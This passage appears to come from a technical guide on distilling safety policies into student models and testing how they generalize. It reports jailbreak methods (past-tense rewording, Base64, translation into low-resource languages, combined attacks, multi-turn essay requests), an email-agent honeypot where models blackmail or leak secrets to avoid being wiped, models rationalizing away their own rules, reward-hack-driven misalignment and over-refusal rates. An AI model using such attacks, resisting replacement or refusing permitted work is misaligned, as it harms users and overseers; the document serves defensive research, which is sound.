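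Training on bare refusals worked badly in three models. In Qwen3 14B it gave the lowest attack success of all, but the model's score on a coding benchmark fell from 63.9% to 25.9%. Every refusal was the same sentence, however, which is about the worst version of refusal training. Lee and colleagues also report that a small Qwen3 model trained on immediate refusals refused 83.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, though the methods they compared differed in more than the answers.

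Reasoning that ends in a safe answer can still be bad training data. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often rejected a harmful request, such as one for a bomb recipe, but its reasoning wavered over whether to adopt the persona that the jailbreak asked for. A safety filter raised the share of examples with this fault from 33% to 66%, because it removed examples with other faults and left these. In sets of 250 examples, removing every other fault didn't help, but removing this one too cut attack success from 45% to 21%. Only 6.6% of the original answers had no faults, so the researchers changed the teacher's instruction instead of filtering more strictly.

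In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) trained models on reasoning tied to five written policies. Two agents running on the same large model took turns correcting the reasoning, and a third pass removed repetition and conflicts with the policies. For comparison, other students trained on the same 5,000 harmful prompts with the dataset's original safe responses. On 200 unsafe requests from real users, a Mistral model answered safely 31% of the time before training, 33.5% after training on the original responses and 86% after training on the reasoning. Qwen 2.5 started at 95.5%, fell to 59.4% with the original responses and reached 96.5% with the reasoning.

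The reasoning students responded safely to about 95% of disguised requests, although their training set wasn't built to include jailbreaks. Compared with training on plain responses, training on reasoning reduced over-refusal in Mistral from 12% to 8% but raised it in Qwen from 2% to 6%. The two sets of answers had different writers, so better writing may account for part of the gain.

The training method can matter more than the reasoning. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, compared training methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using matched prompts and computing power. Reinforcement learning without any reasoning gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and reinforcement learning with reasoning did best. Supervised students tended to overfit to the kinds of prompts they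 had trained on, a problem that any pipeline risks if it stops after imitating the teacher.

### Whether the reasoning decides the answer

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* by Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), who trained a simple classifier on four reasoning models' internal activity at the first token of the reasoning. It predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, scoring 0.84 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled several answers, the answers nearly always agreed. Between 71% and 92% of the apparent reversals in the reasoning had no measurable effect on the outcome.

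Ri and colleagues also tested six training methods meant to improve safety reasoning, and most of the gains in safety came with more over-refusal. In these tests, Lee and colleagues' method cut Qwen3 8B's harmful answers from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 6% to 44.6%. Lee and colleagues had measured only 1.2% on XSTest, so the measured refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. Ri and colleagues didn't test students trained on plain refusals, so their results don't contradict the comparisons above.

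The two sets of findings may be compatible, because training on reasoning could improve how the student interprets a request even if the reasoning it writes later seldom changes the decision. Kim and colleagues found that, before writing any reasoning, their reasoning-trained model separated harmful from harmless prompts better than the other models did. A developer could check this explanation by testing the same student with its reasoning switched off.

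Reasoning can also make a model less safe. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after training on harmless reasoning tasks, complied with harmful requests despite their safety training. No adversarial prompt was needed, because the models came to treat the requests as less harmful while reasoning about them. A student given the address script might reason that the names are probably the programmer's own customers and carry on. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training data largely fixed the problem.

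### Which prompts reasoning can replace

Reasoning in the training answers seems able to replace many of the disguised versions of a familiar harm in the prompt set. Wang and colleagues' student models trained on plain requests and then resisted nearly all the shared templates and fake ciphers, but they often failed on persuasive scenarios. A developer whose training answers reason well can probably include fewer kinds of disguise, but should keep some persuasive scenarios.

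Training on answers that reason from the policy doesn't remove the need for harmless prompts. When Zhang and colleagues left out their 100 harmless examples, attack success fell below about 2%, but over-refusal rose as high as 54.7%. In Kim and colleagues' early runs with only harmful prompts, the model stopped reasoning at length and refused harmless requests too.

It also cannot supply a rule that the student never learned, such as the clause about inferring emotions at work. For such a clause, the training set still needs prompts on both sides of the boundary, with reasoning that cites the rule and the exception.

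The privacy clause is somewhere in between. Zhang and colleagues' checklist includes a line on privacy, so a student that runs through the list on every request would at least check for privacy problems when a programmer sends half a script. None of these studies tested that kind of change in format, so the code prompts should stay in the set until a student trained without them passes on held-out scripts.

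## Teaching the policy through documents as well as examples

A student that passes every test of the privacy clause, scripts included, may have learned either that helping a stranger find someone can get that person hurt, or that it should avoid anything that could get its developer sued. Both rules fit every example in the prompt set. They lead to different responses only in unusual cases, such as when a user wants to look up a trial witness in a public land register, which is legal but could get the witness killed.

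Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training pipeline as underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They found that models whose training differed only in the random seed could match on such data and still behave very differently on other inputs.

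The same problem appears when a model tries to work out the rules behind a set of examples. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes two language models that each inferred a list of principles from the same human preferences between chatbot answers. One list was mostly about understanding the user's feelings and relationships, and the other was more about practical advice and keeping the conversation going. The two lists predicted held-out preferences about equally well (65.7% and 66.0% accuracy).

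Boundary pairs eliminate some wrong rules, but a developer can write them only for distinctions that somebody has thought of. Document training instead has the model read about the policy and the reasons for it, as well as practice following it.

### The cheese experiment

*Model Spec Midtraining* adds a stage between pretraining on general text and fine-tuning on example conversations. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the policy.

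The researchers first tried this on a toy problem. In their example conversations, an assistant states its preferences in cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. An assistant might say this because it values affordable things, because it values American things, or because it just likes cream cheese. They wrote two policies with the same cheese preferences, one based on affordability and the other on pro-American values. They trained a separate Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each policy, then trained both models on the same cheese conversations.

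The affordability model preferred cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, while the other model endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and then on general conversations, instead of the cheese conversations, showed the values less strongly.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment with six models. They wanted to know whether the documents change what the cheese examples teach or simply push the model toward a value directly. With $T$ for how strongly a model shows the value, the test is whether

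$$\big[T(\text{documents, cheese}) - T(\text{cheese})\big] - \big[T(\text{documents}) - T(\text{neither})\big] > 0.$$

The first bracket is the effect of the documents when the cheese examples follow, and the second is their effect when they don't. Of the twelve results from six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The interaction was 0.16 for pro-American values and −0.04 for affordability in the Llama model, and 0.01 and 0.20 in Mistral's Nemo. Each condition had only one training run, but the effect seems real in some models and too inconsistent to rely on.

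### An email agent that may be replaced

The more serious test uses an evaluation of agentic misalignment that Anthropic published in 2025. The model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company secrets or endangering an employee. Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it offers the model a tempting but wrong way to reach its goal.

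*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn, et al., 2026) quotes some of the models' reasoning from one version of the blackmail scenario. The agent's goal is to serve American interests, and the emails reveal that a man named Kyle plans to wipe the agent and is having an affair. Models that choose blackmail often reason that they can't serve those interests once they are wiped.

To prepare models for this evaluation, *Model Spec Midtraining* used a policy about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. The policy explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't trust the argument that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The examples were single-turn conversations without tools. The baseline, modeled on the first stage of deliberative alignment, used such conversations with the reasoning included,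 but no documents. The table shows how often the agent acted harmfully, in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the policy | 68 | 54 |
| Examples with reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then examples with reasoning | 5 | 7 |

When Baines and colleagues tested the released models, they got 3% and 11% for the bottom row, so these results hold up much better than the cheese results. Training on documents alone did far worse than the combination. Training on documents and then on examples without reasoning also beat the baseline in both models, which is useful to developers who prefer not to train the chain of thought directly because monitors rely on it.

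The evaluation differs from the training examples in almost every part of its format. It has long contexts and tools, and the agent has to notice the opportunity for itself. Its subject is much closer to that of the examples, since the policy was written for exactly this kind of temptation. These results are evidence that documents help a clause carry over from chat to agents, but they don't test whether documents help with a clause that has no examples.

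The researchers also varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000, keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Training on both did better than training on examples alone at every size. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the examples had no reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. At the largest sizes, however, Qwen3 trained only on examples with reasoning caught up, and both versions came so close to zero that the test can't distinguish between them. Each size also had only one training run. A developer who has tens of thousands of good reasoning examples may gain little from the documents.

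### Clauses without examples, and examples that conflict

Documents would be most valuable if they could cover clauses that the prompt set leaves out. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where the model assigns crews to trading voyages under a seven-clause charter. The documents described all seven clauses, but the examples required only five. Models given unrelated text instead of the documents followed the other two clauses 19% of the time (GLM-4.5-Air) and 26% of the time (Gemma 3 27B). With the documents, these rates rose to 53% and 37%. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two clauses only in general terms, without worked cases.

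In a second test, the documents described a fictional version of the Python programming language, and the examples demonstrated four of its rules. Models used four other rules, which appeared only in the documents, less often as training on the examples continued. In the largest model, use of these rules fell from 75% to 50%. Documents are therefore a poor substitute for prompts when the prompt set is missing a clause. A developer who does use documents should include worked cases in them and still keep some examples of every clause in the prompt set.

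A few bad examples can also undo much of what the documents teach. In the trading world, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time when the examples fitted both the charter and a rival rule of always choosing the cheapest crew. When 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) favored the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In the email agent experiment, reversing 2% of the example answers for Qwen2.5 raised harmful actions from 6% to 31% with documents, compared with 65% without them.

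In a set of 3,000 prompts, 2% is 60 answers, and a teacher that misreads one clause could get that many wrong. These experiments used deliberate reversals, which are probably worse than ordinary mistakes, but the results are still a good reason to check the teacher's answers before spending money on documents.

### More clauses or more reasons

Someone revising a policy has to decide whether to add clauses or explain the existing ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts that early work on Constitutional AI found some support for both options. Models trained on a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, behaved surprisingly well, but specific principles gave developers more control. A model given a vague principle fills in its meaning from pretraining data, and the developer may not discover how until after release.

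*Model Spec Midtraining* reports a more direct comparison of three policies with the same five core rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values and motives behind each one, and the third split each rule into many subrules to match the second in length. The amount of training was the same for all three. Both longer policies reduced harmful actions in the email test.

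The versions differed more in how often they led to policy misuse, the researchers' term for when a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, it was 6%, 2% and 0%.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found almost no benefit from including reasons in the policy. They used documents, context distillation and reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on three policies that shared five rules. The first policy gave no reasons, and the second said only that the model must follow the rules because its constitution assigns them. The third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. For example, it said the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. In the email test,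 the models trained on the first two policies acted harmfully somewhat more often than the original gpt-oss-20b, and the model trained on the third did so about as often as the original.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests rewritten as math problems. By the end of training, 92% of the models' harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife is "just a small weapon". The rate was about the same for all three models.

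The study did only one training run for each policy. National advantage is also a strange reason not to help somebody make a weapon, so the study is stronger evidence that an arbitrary reason adds nothing than that a good reason doesn't help. A sentence about stalking and violence would be easy to add to the privacy clause and might help with the witness. A more arbitrary clause, such as the one about inferring emotions at work, still needs its exceptions spelled out.

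### Anthropic's constitution and stories

Kutasov and colleagues used documents at a much larger scale after Claude 4 models blackmailed people in the email test. They concluded that the models' safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, didn't cover situations like this one, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining. On this view, the model treats the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction about AI often does. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

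To change those expectations, Anthropic had Claude write documents about its constitution:

1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It divides them into several thousand subtypes, for example a French podcast known for its skepticism about AI progress.
3. It writes several documents of each subtype, with the constitution in its context.
4. A new instance of Claude reviews and rewrites each document.

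Some of the documents are critical of the constitution. The documents that worked best resembled ordinary web text or discussed the constitution the way a student might write about their country's. When the researchers turned the same documents into chat questions and answers, models recalled the constitution less accurately and made up more about it.

The corpus also included fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In one set of about 12,000, the narration described how the character thinks through a decision, sets boundaries or copes with self-criticism. Many of the stories were about difficult conversations with users, and they weren't about blackmail. Adding them to the other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot failures by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

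Training on a large set of constitutional documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens, although the smaller sets also had a slightly different mix of documents. The model still resorted to blackmail in nearly one run in five, and Anthropic combines the documents with example conversations and reinforcement learning.

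The gain persisted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues further trained four versions of a small Claude model on harmlessness tasks, three of which had already trained on the documents. Those three stayed ahead of the fourth throughout. However, the further training rewarded the kind of behavior that the documents describe.

The documents had less effect under other kinds of reinforcement learning. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers, their policy-trained models were slower than the original model to learn to give them, but reached about the same rate after 120 steps. In the trading world, where the examples fitted both rules, Baines and colleagues found that documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 with reinforcement learning without reasoning. A developer who plans more reinforcement learning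 should therefore repeat the safety tests after it.

### Knowing the policy without following it

A model can describe a policy accurately and still not act on it. The models that Baines and colleagues trained on conflicting examples still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, but chose the cheapest crew. Similarly, Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes early versions of Gemini 3 Flash that could list the desired traits after reading documents about them but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Later versions did better. Example conversations improved results on all four of the team's safety tests, and documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gain from the conversations. These improvements followed weeks of failed attempts, many of which severely damaged the model's general abilities.

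Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap between their models' answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the model has learned a good deal about Claude without fully identifying with it. A developer should ask both questions but rely more on tests of behavior than on either answer.

Documents about well-behaved AIs don't always help, either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three models similar to o4-mini. The first was trained on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs choose the right action, the second on scenarios in which AIs misbehave, and the third on neither. All three then had reasoning training without any safety examples. The first model did best on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but the three had about the same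 average score on agentic tests. The documents didn't explain a policy, and the models weren't then trained on examples of following one, so the result is consistent with the finding that documents alone did little for the Qwen email agents.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) suggests that documents can add a new association to a model but do not easily replace an old one. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests often become misaligned in other ways, apparently because they associate cheating with bad character. The researchers tried to break this link by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described such cheating as a helpful way to expose flaws in tests. The model then defended this view, even in debate. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained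 on the documents. Other documents, which linked cheating to particular ethical views, did lead cheating models to adopt those views.

This could explain why documents worked for cheese, where the link to a value was new, but the mechanism isn't settled. Kutasov and colleagues don't know why documents teach the constitution better than chats do, or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well as theirs. Their honeypots cover only blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes, though they also ran a broader automated audit.

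Because so much is unsettled, a developer should test document training on the actual policy. Following the interaction formula from the cheese experiment, they could train four students, one with documents, one with examples, one with both and one with neither, and compare them on held-out address scripts and on a clause that only the documents mention.

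## Testing on rare, encoded and foreign-language requests

A random sample held out from the prompt set mostly tests memory, because almost every test prompt closely resembles one in the training data. To measure generalization, the developer has to withhold whole kinds of prompts from training and test on those.

### Withholding whole kinds of prompts

In the grid of clauses, formats and languages, the developer might withhold fiction, Swahili and one entire clause. They might also withhold encodings such as Base64, which turns a sentence into a string of letters and digits that looks like nonsense to a person but that a capable model can read. If the training set has code requests only in English and Portuguese prompts only as direct questions, tests of the privacy clause fall into four groups:

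| Distance from training | Example |
|---|---|
| Familiar combination, new request | A new direct question in English |
| Familiar parts, new combination | The address script in Portuguese |
| One part missing from training | A direct question in Swahili |
| Two or more parts missing | A short story in Swahili |

Each group needs its own failure rate, because an average mostly reflects how many prompts each group contains. In OpenAI's study of documents about well-behaved AIs, described earlier, the documents clearly helped on tests close to the training data but did not help on agentic tests. On chat tests, documents about misbehaving AIs raised scores about as much as those about well-behaved AIs. An average over all three kinds of test would have looked like a small general benefit.

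Counting missing parts is a crude measure of a prompt's distance from the training set. *Broadening the training set for alignment* describes a network that has seen forks with three to five tines and then meets one with six. The network may well get it wrong because the number of tines is new, even though the material, lighting and overall shape are familiar. A prompt can likewise resemble the training set in every way except the one that matters, so the developer should check whether failures actually increase from one group to the next.

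Withholding Swahili from training makes the student worse for Swahili speakers. The developer can avoid this by training several test students, each missing a different language or format, and then training the released student on everything. The test students' results give the developer an estimate of how well the training recipe carries over to a language nobody thought to include. Egida's split by subject and attack style used the same principle.

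A low failure rate in Swahili doesn't prove that the distillation transferred, since the starting model may already have had safety training in Swahili. The developer therefore needs the failure rate $F$ for the starting model, for a student trained without Swahili and for a student trained with it:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{F_{\text{start}} - F_{\text{withheld}}}{F_{\text{start}} - F_{\text{included}}}.$$

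If the three rates are 60%, 24% and 15%, training in other languages achieved 80% of the reduction that training with Swahili would have. Testing the teacher in Swahili is also useful, because if it fails with the policy in its context, the student may have copied it perfectly.

Every group also needs permitted requests, to catch a student that refuses everything in Swahili.

### Mismatched generalization

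*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the standard explanation of why safety training fails on unusual inputs. The first cause it proposed is competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalization, where safety training does not generalize to a domain in which the model is capable. Pretraining on a large part of the internet teaches a model to read Base64 and dozens of languages, while the safety data may contain only plain English. The model can then understand and answer a harmful request in a form that its safety training never included.

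Under this definition, a student that can't read an encoding will pass a safety test in it. Suppose a student understands 40% of the encoded requests and has a measured failure rate of 20% across all of them. It fails on half of the requests it understands, and a more capable successor with the same safety training could fail on half of all the requests. Testers can measure how often the student understands the encoding by adding harmless requests written in it.

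Combinations of familiar attacks can also be out of distribution. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model resists separately can succeed together, and treats this as another case of mismatched generalization. These combinations are the second group in the table. A developer could easily leave them out, assuming that the training set already covers each technique.

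### Deliberative alignment on encoded and multilingual attacks

In an experiment of this kind, described in OpenAI's 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, the developers left part of the safety data out of training and then tested the model on encoded and multilingual attacks. OpenAI bases its claim of strong generalization on this experiment. A plausible explanation for such a result is that a reasoning model can decode or translate a request into plain English in its chain of thought, then compare it with the policy as usual.

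Encodings and translations were already well-known attacks in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, pointed out that OpenAI's tests used jailbreaks essentially designed for models without deliberative alignment, so new attacks aimed at the chain of thought might work better. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, published in January 2025, likewise specifies "known jailbreaks" when it says the method brought the model level with the best results. A later paper, *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, reports that reinforcement learning on varied cases generalized better than relying on a fixed list of rules.

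### The past tense

Putting a request in the past tense is one of the simplest changes of wording, but models handled it worse than many elaborate disguises. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did the thing in the past. They tried each request up to 20 times and counted a success if any attempt worked.

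| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

Retries explain only part of the increase, since a single past-tense attempt worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time. These figures come from a GPT-4 judge. With a stricter Llama judge, the success rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 50% for both o1 models. Many of the o1 answers were also too general to be of much use to an attacker.

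The o1 results are some evidence against the claim that deliberative alignment generalizes strongly, because OpenAI had trained these models to reason about its policies. In the successful attacks, the summary of the model's reasoning often included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model then treated it as a question about history and answered. A separate filter on the model's inputs blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

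Attacks worked nearly every time for requests about hacking and fraud, and less often for requests about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more words that are often enough on their own to trigger a refusal. The keyword student from the privacy example has the same weakness of relying on particular words.

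They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 2% of the training mixture, attack success fell from 74% to 24%, and over-refusal of harmless requests on the same topics rose from 3% to 6%. With 5% refusals, attack success fell to zero but over-refusal reached 22%. With 30%, over-refusal was 61%. So the model easily learned to refuse harmful past-tense requests once its training included them. Adding harmless historical questions written to match the harmful ones might have limited the over-refusal, but the data had none.

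Later work lowered the rate without training on past-tense prompts. But the students in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* still failed on 17% to 19% of single past-tense attempts, and the experiment on GPT-4o shows how much retries can add. Current models may well resist this wording, because developers have known about it since 2024. Tests should include ordinary changes of grammar, such as tense, person and mood, as well as published attacks.

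### The same request in fourteen languages

How well safety training transfers across languages depends heavily on the language, though studies before Andriushchenko and Flammarion's had found that it transfers well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion contrasted languages with tenses, suggesting that a model represents the same concept similarly in different languages but has to represent different tenses differently.

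In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful English prompts into 13 other languages. They translated the models' answers back into English and used WildGuard to classify them. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with in six of the languages.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
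|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Safety training transferred almost completely to Spanish but hardly at all to Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa. These results measure only how often the model complied, and a model that writes poor Yoruba may comply without giving useful help.

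The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and called the difference a "refusal direction". Removing the English direction from the model's activity made it comply in every language, and removing directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect. In Yoruba, removing the English direction raised Gemma's compliance from 57% to 87%. The models therefore seem to refuse through much the same mechanism in all these languages. Outside English, the failure often occurs before this mechanism acts, because the models' internal activity separates harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly. This suggests that a Yoruba prompt set should contain both harmful and harmless requests, so that the student learns to tell them apart.

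Results from 2026 show that some open models have largely closed the gap between languages, while others haven't. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) studies multilingual safety training that leaves out 16 languages, and also measures how well leading open models resist translated attacks. The table shows attack success rates in percent for Bengali and some of the less widely spoken languages.

| Language | Qwen 27B | gpt-oss | Olmo 32B | Llama 70B | Gemma 31B |
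|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian | 0.3 | 0.6 | 25.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Amharic | 0.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.6 | 4.7 |
| Basque | 0.6 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 5.7 | 10.3 |
| Bengali | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25.1 | 14.0 | 3.6 |
| Bosnian | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

Attacks on Qwen succeed less than 1% of the time in all five languages. Attacks on Olmo succeed about a quarter of the time in Albanian and Bengali but only 7.8% of the time in Amharic. Olmo may be safer in Amharic, or it may be too weak in the language to give a harmful answer, and testing it on harmless Amharic requests would help to show which. The riskiest languages also differ between models (Gemma does worst in Basque, Llama in Bengali), so a developer can't rely on a list of risky languages from another model.

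*Minionese*, a 2026 benchmark, offers a good format for reporting such tests. It gives the attack success rate for each combination of language, disguise and model, along with the difference from the English rate. But it counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, so confused answers in a language the model handles poorly can inflate the rate.

### Distilling refusals in several languages

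Adding translated prompts to a distillation set doesn't always help. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2025) describes an attempt to teach three small students to refuse as OpenAI's o1-mini does, using about 28,000 multilingual jailbreak prompts. On a separate multilingual benchmark, training raised the attack success rate for all three students, by up to 16.6 percentage points. The effect on languages missing from the training data varied with the student's base model. Removing the teacher's "boundary" refusals, which the researchers identified as a main source of the increase, reduced it and in some cases reversed it. A developer who tested these students only on the training prompts could easily have missed the increase.

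The language of the reasoning may matter too. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* reports a small experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, in which translating the chain of thought as well as the prompt improved safety across languages. BlueDot suggests, but does not claim to have proved, that this is because a model trained on English reasoning has to apply it in another language when the user writes in that language.

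Harmless requests are also worse off outside English. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with versions from which the refusal direction had gone. They used harmless requests that sound sensitive, in English and five other languages, and a judge model picked the more helpful answer of each pair. The cost of safety training in language $L$ is the share of pairs in which the version without refusals wins:

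$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{answer without safety behavior preferred} \mid L).$$

Most of the non-English languages had greater drawbacks than English, and many of them also got less protection against harmful requests. Chinese got nearly as much protection as English but still had greater drawbacks in most of the models. Thai in Llama 3.3 was an exception, with slightly more protection than English and slightly greater drawbacks. Thai was the only one of the five languages that Llama 3.3 officially supports.

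On two of the three sets of requests, refusals explained little of the loss. The safety-trained models answered, but with fewer practical steps and less detail, which an over-refusal rate would not measure. In distillation, a developer can similarly compare the student's answers with those of the teacher, which has the policy in its context and so shows how much help the policy allows.

### What a clean test proves

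Even a well-designed test is tiny compared with the number of requests a product receives. If a student fails on a share $p$ of requests, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of passing all of them is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the student model handles 300 test prompts without a failure, it could still fail up to about 1% of the time, at 95% confidence. That rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million such requests. The developer would need about three million prompts with no failures to lower the bound to one in a million. A single failure in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

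The bound is often higher than it looks because the prompts aren't independent. Three hundred prompts made by translating 30 requests into ten languages may succeed or fail together. They would then provide little more evidence than 30 prompts, and the bound would be closer to 10%. The bound is also higher for any single language or format, because fewer prompts test it. If a model handles all 25 Swahili prompts correctly, its failure rate in Swahili could still be as high as about 11%.

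The 1% bound also applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Suppose 270 of the 300 prompts are in English and 30 are in Portuguese, which matches the product's traffic. A student that never fails in English but fails on 8% of Portuguese requests has an overall failure rate of 0.8%, which is within the bound, and has about an 8% chance of passing all 300 prompts. If the product then launches in Brazil and half of its requests are in Portuguese, the failure rate rises to 4%, although the student hasn't changed. Attackers shift the distribution on purpose by looking for prompts on which the student fails and reusing them.

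### Forecasting rare failures

A test that records only whether each answer was safe does not measure how likely a prompt is to draw a harmful one. A prompt that draws a harmful answer once in a hundred samples will usually pass a single test, but it is far more worrying than a prompt that never does so. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to show.

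They call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. Let $Q(n)$ be the value that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, so $Q(1000)$ is roughly the highest probability that a developer should expect to find among 1,000 prompts. They found that the top end of the distribution often follows a simple pattern,

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

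If $Q(100)$ is 0.1% and $Q(1000)$ is 1%, then $-\log Q$ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The formula predicts that it will fall by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 5%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have shown nothing alarming.

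Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, generating up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. In most of the experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings in their test of the single worst query, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the highest-risk ones.

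A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can still distinguish a failure that will probably never occur from one that will occur every day. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one query would succeed on more than half of attempts. The method also worked for ordinary use, where the researchers varied the system prompt instead of the question. They forecast how likely the worst system prompt was to make Claude choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

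Harmful answers can also add up when no single prompt is likely to produce one. If each of a million requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the developer should expect about ten harmful answers. Sampling 100 answers to each of 300 such prompts would most likely find no harmful ones.

The forecasts depend on the same assumption as the 3/n bound. Jones and colleagues studied increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries, but kept the kind of query the same. They note that attackers adapt and that users put models to new uses. A forecast based on English questions therefore predicts the worst English question in a larger sample, but doesn't cover Portuguese scripts. A developer could make a separate forecast for each withheld language and format, and repeat it on real traffic after release. If the highest probabilities in one group start to rise, the developer may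 still have time to add prompts before the failures become common.

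## Testing on long conversations

Suppose a school gives its pupils a tutoring assistant whose policy forbids writing their graded essays. A pupil asks about the themes of *Romeo and Juliet*, then for an outline of an essay on fate, then for a sample opening paragraph. After three more sample paragraphs, the pupil writes, "Great, now put those together and fix the transitions." A tutor may provide outlines, samples and light editing, but by fulfilling all of these requests in turn, the assistant writes the essay.

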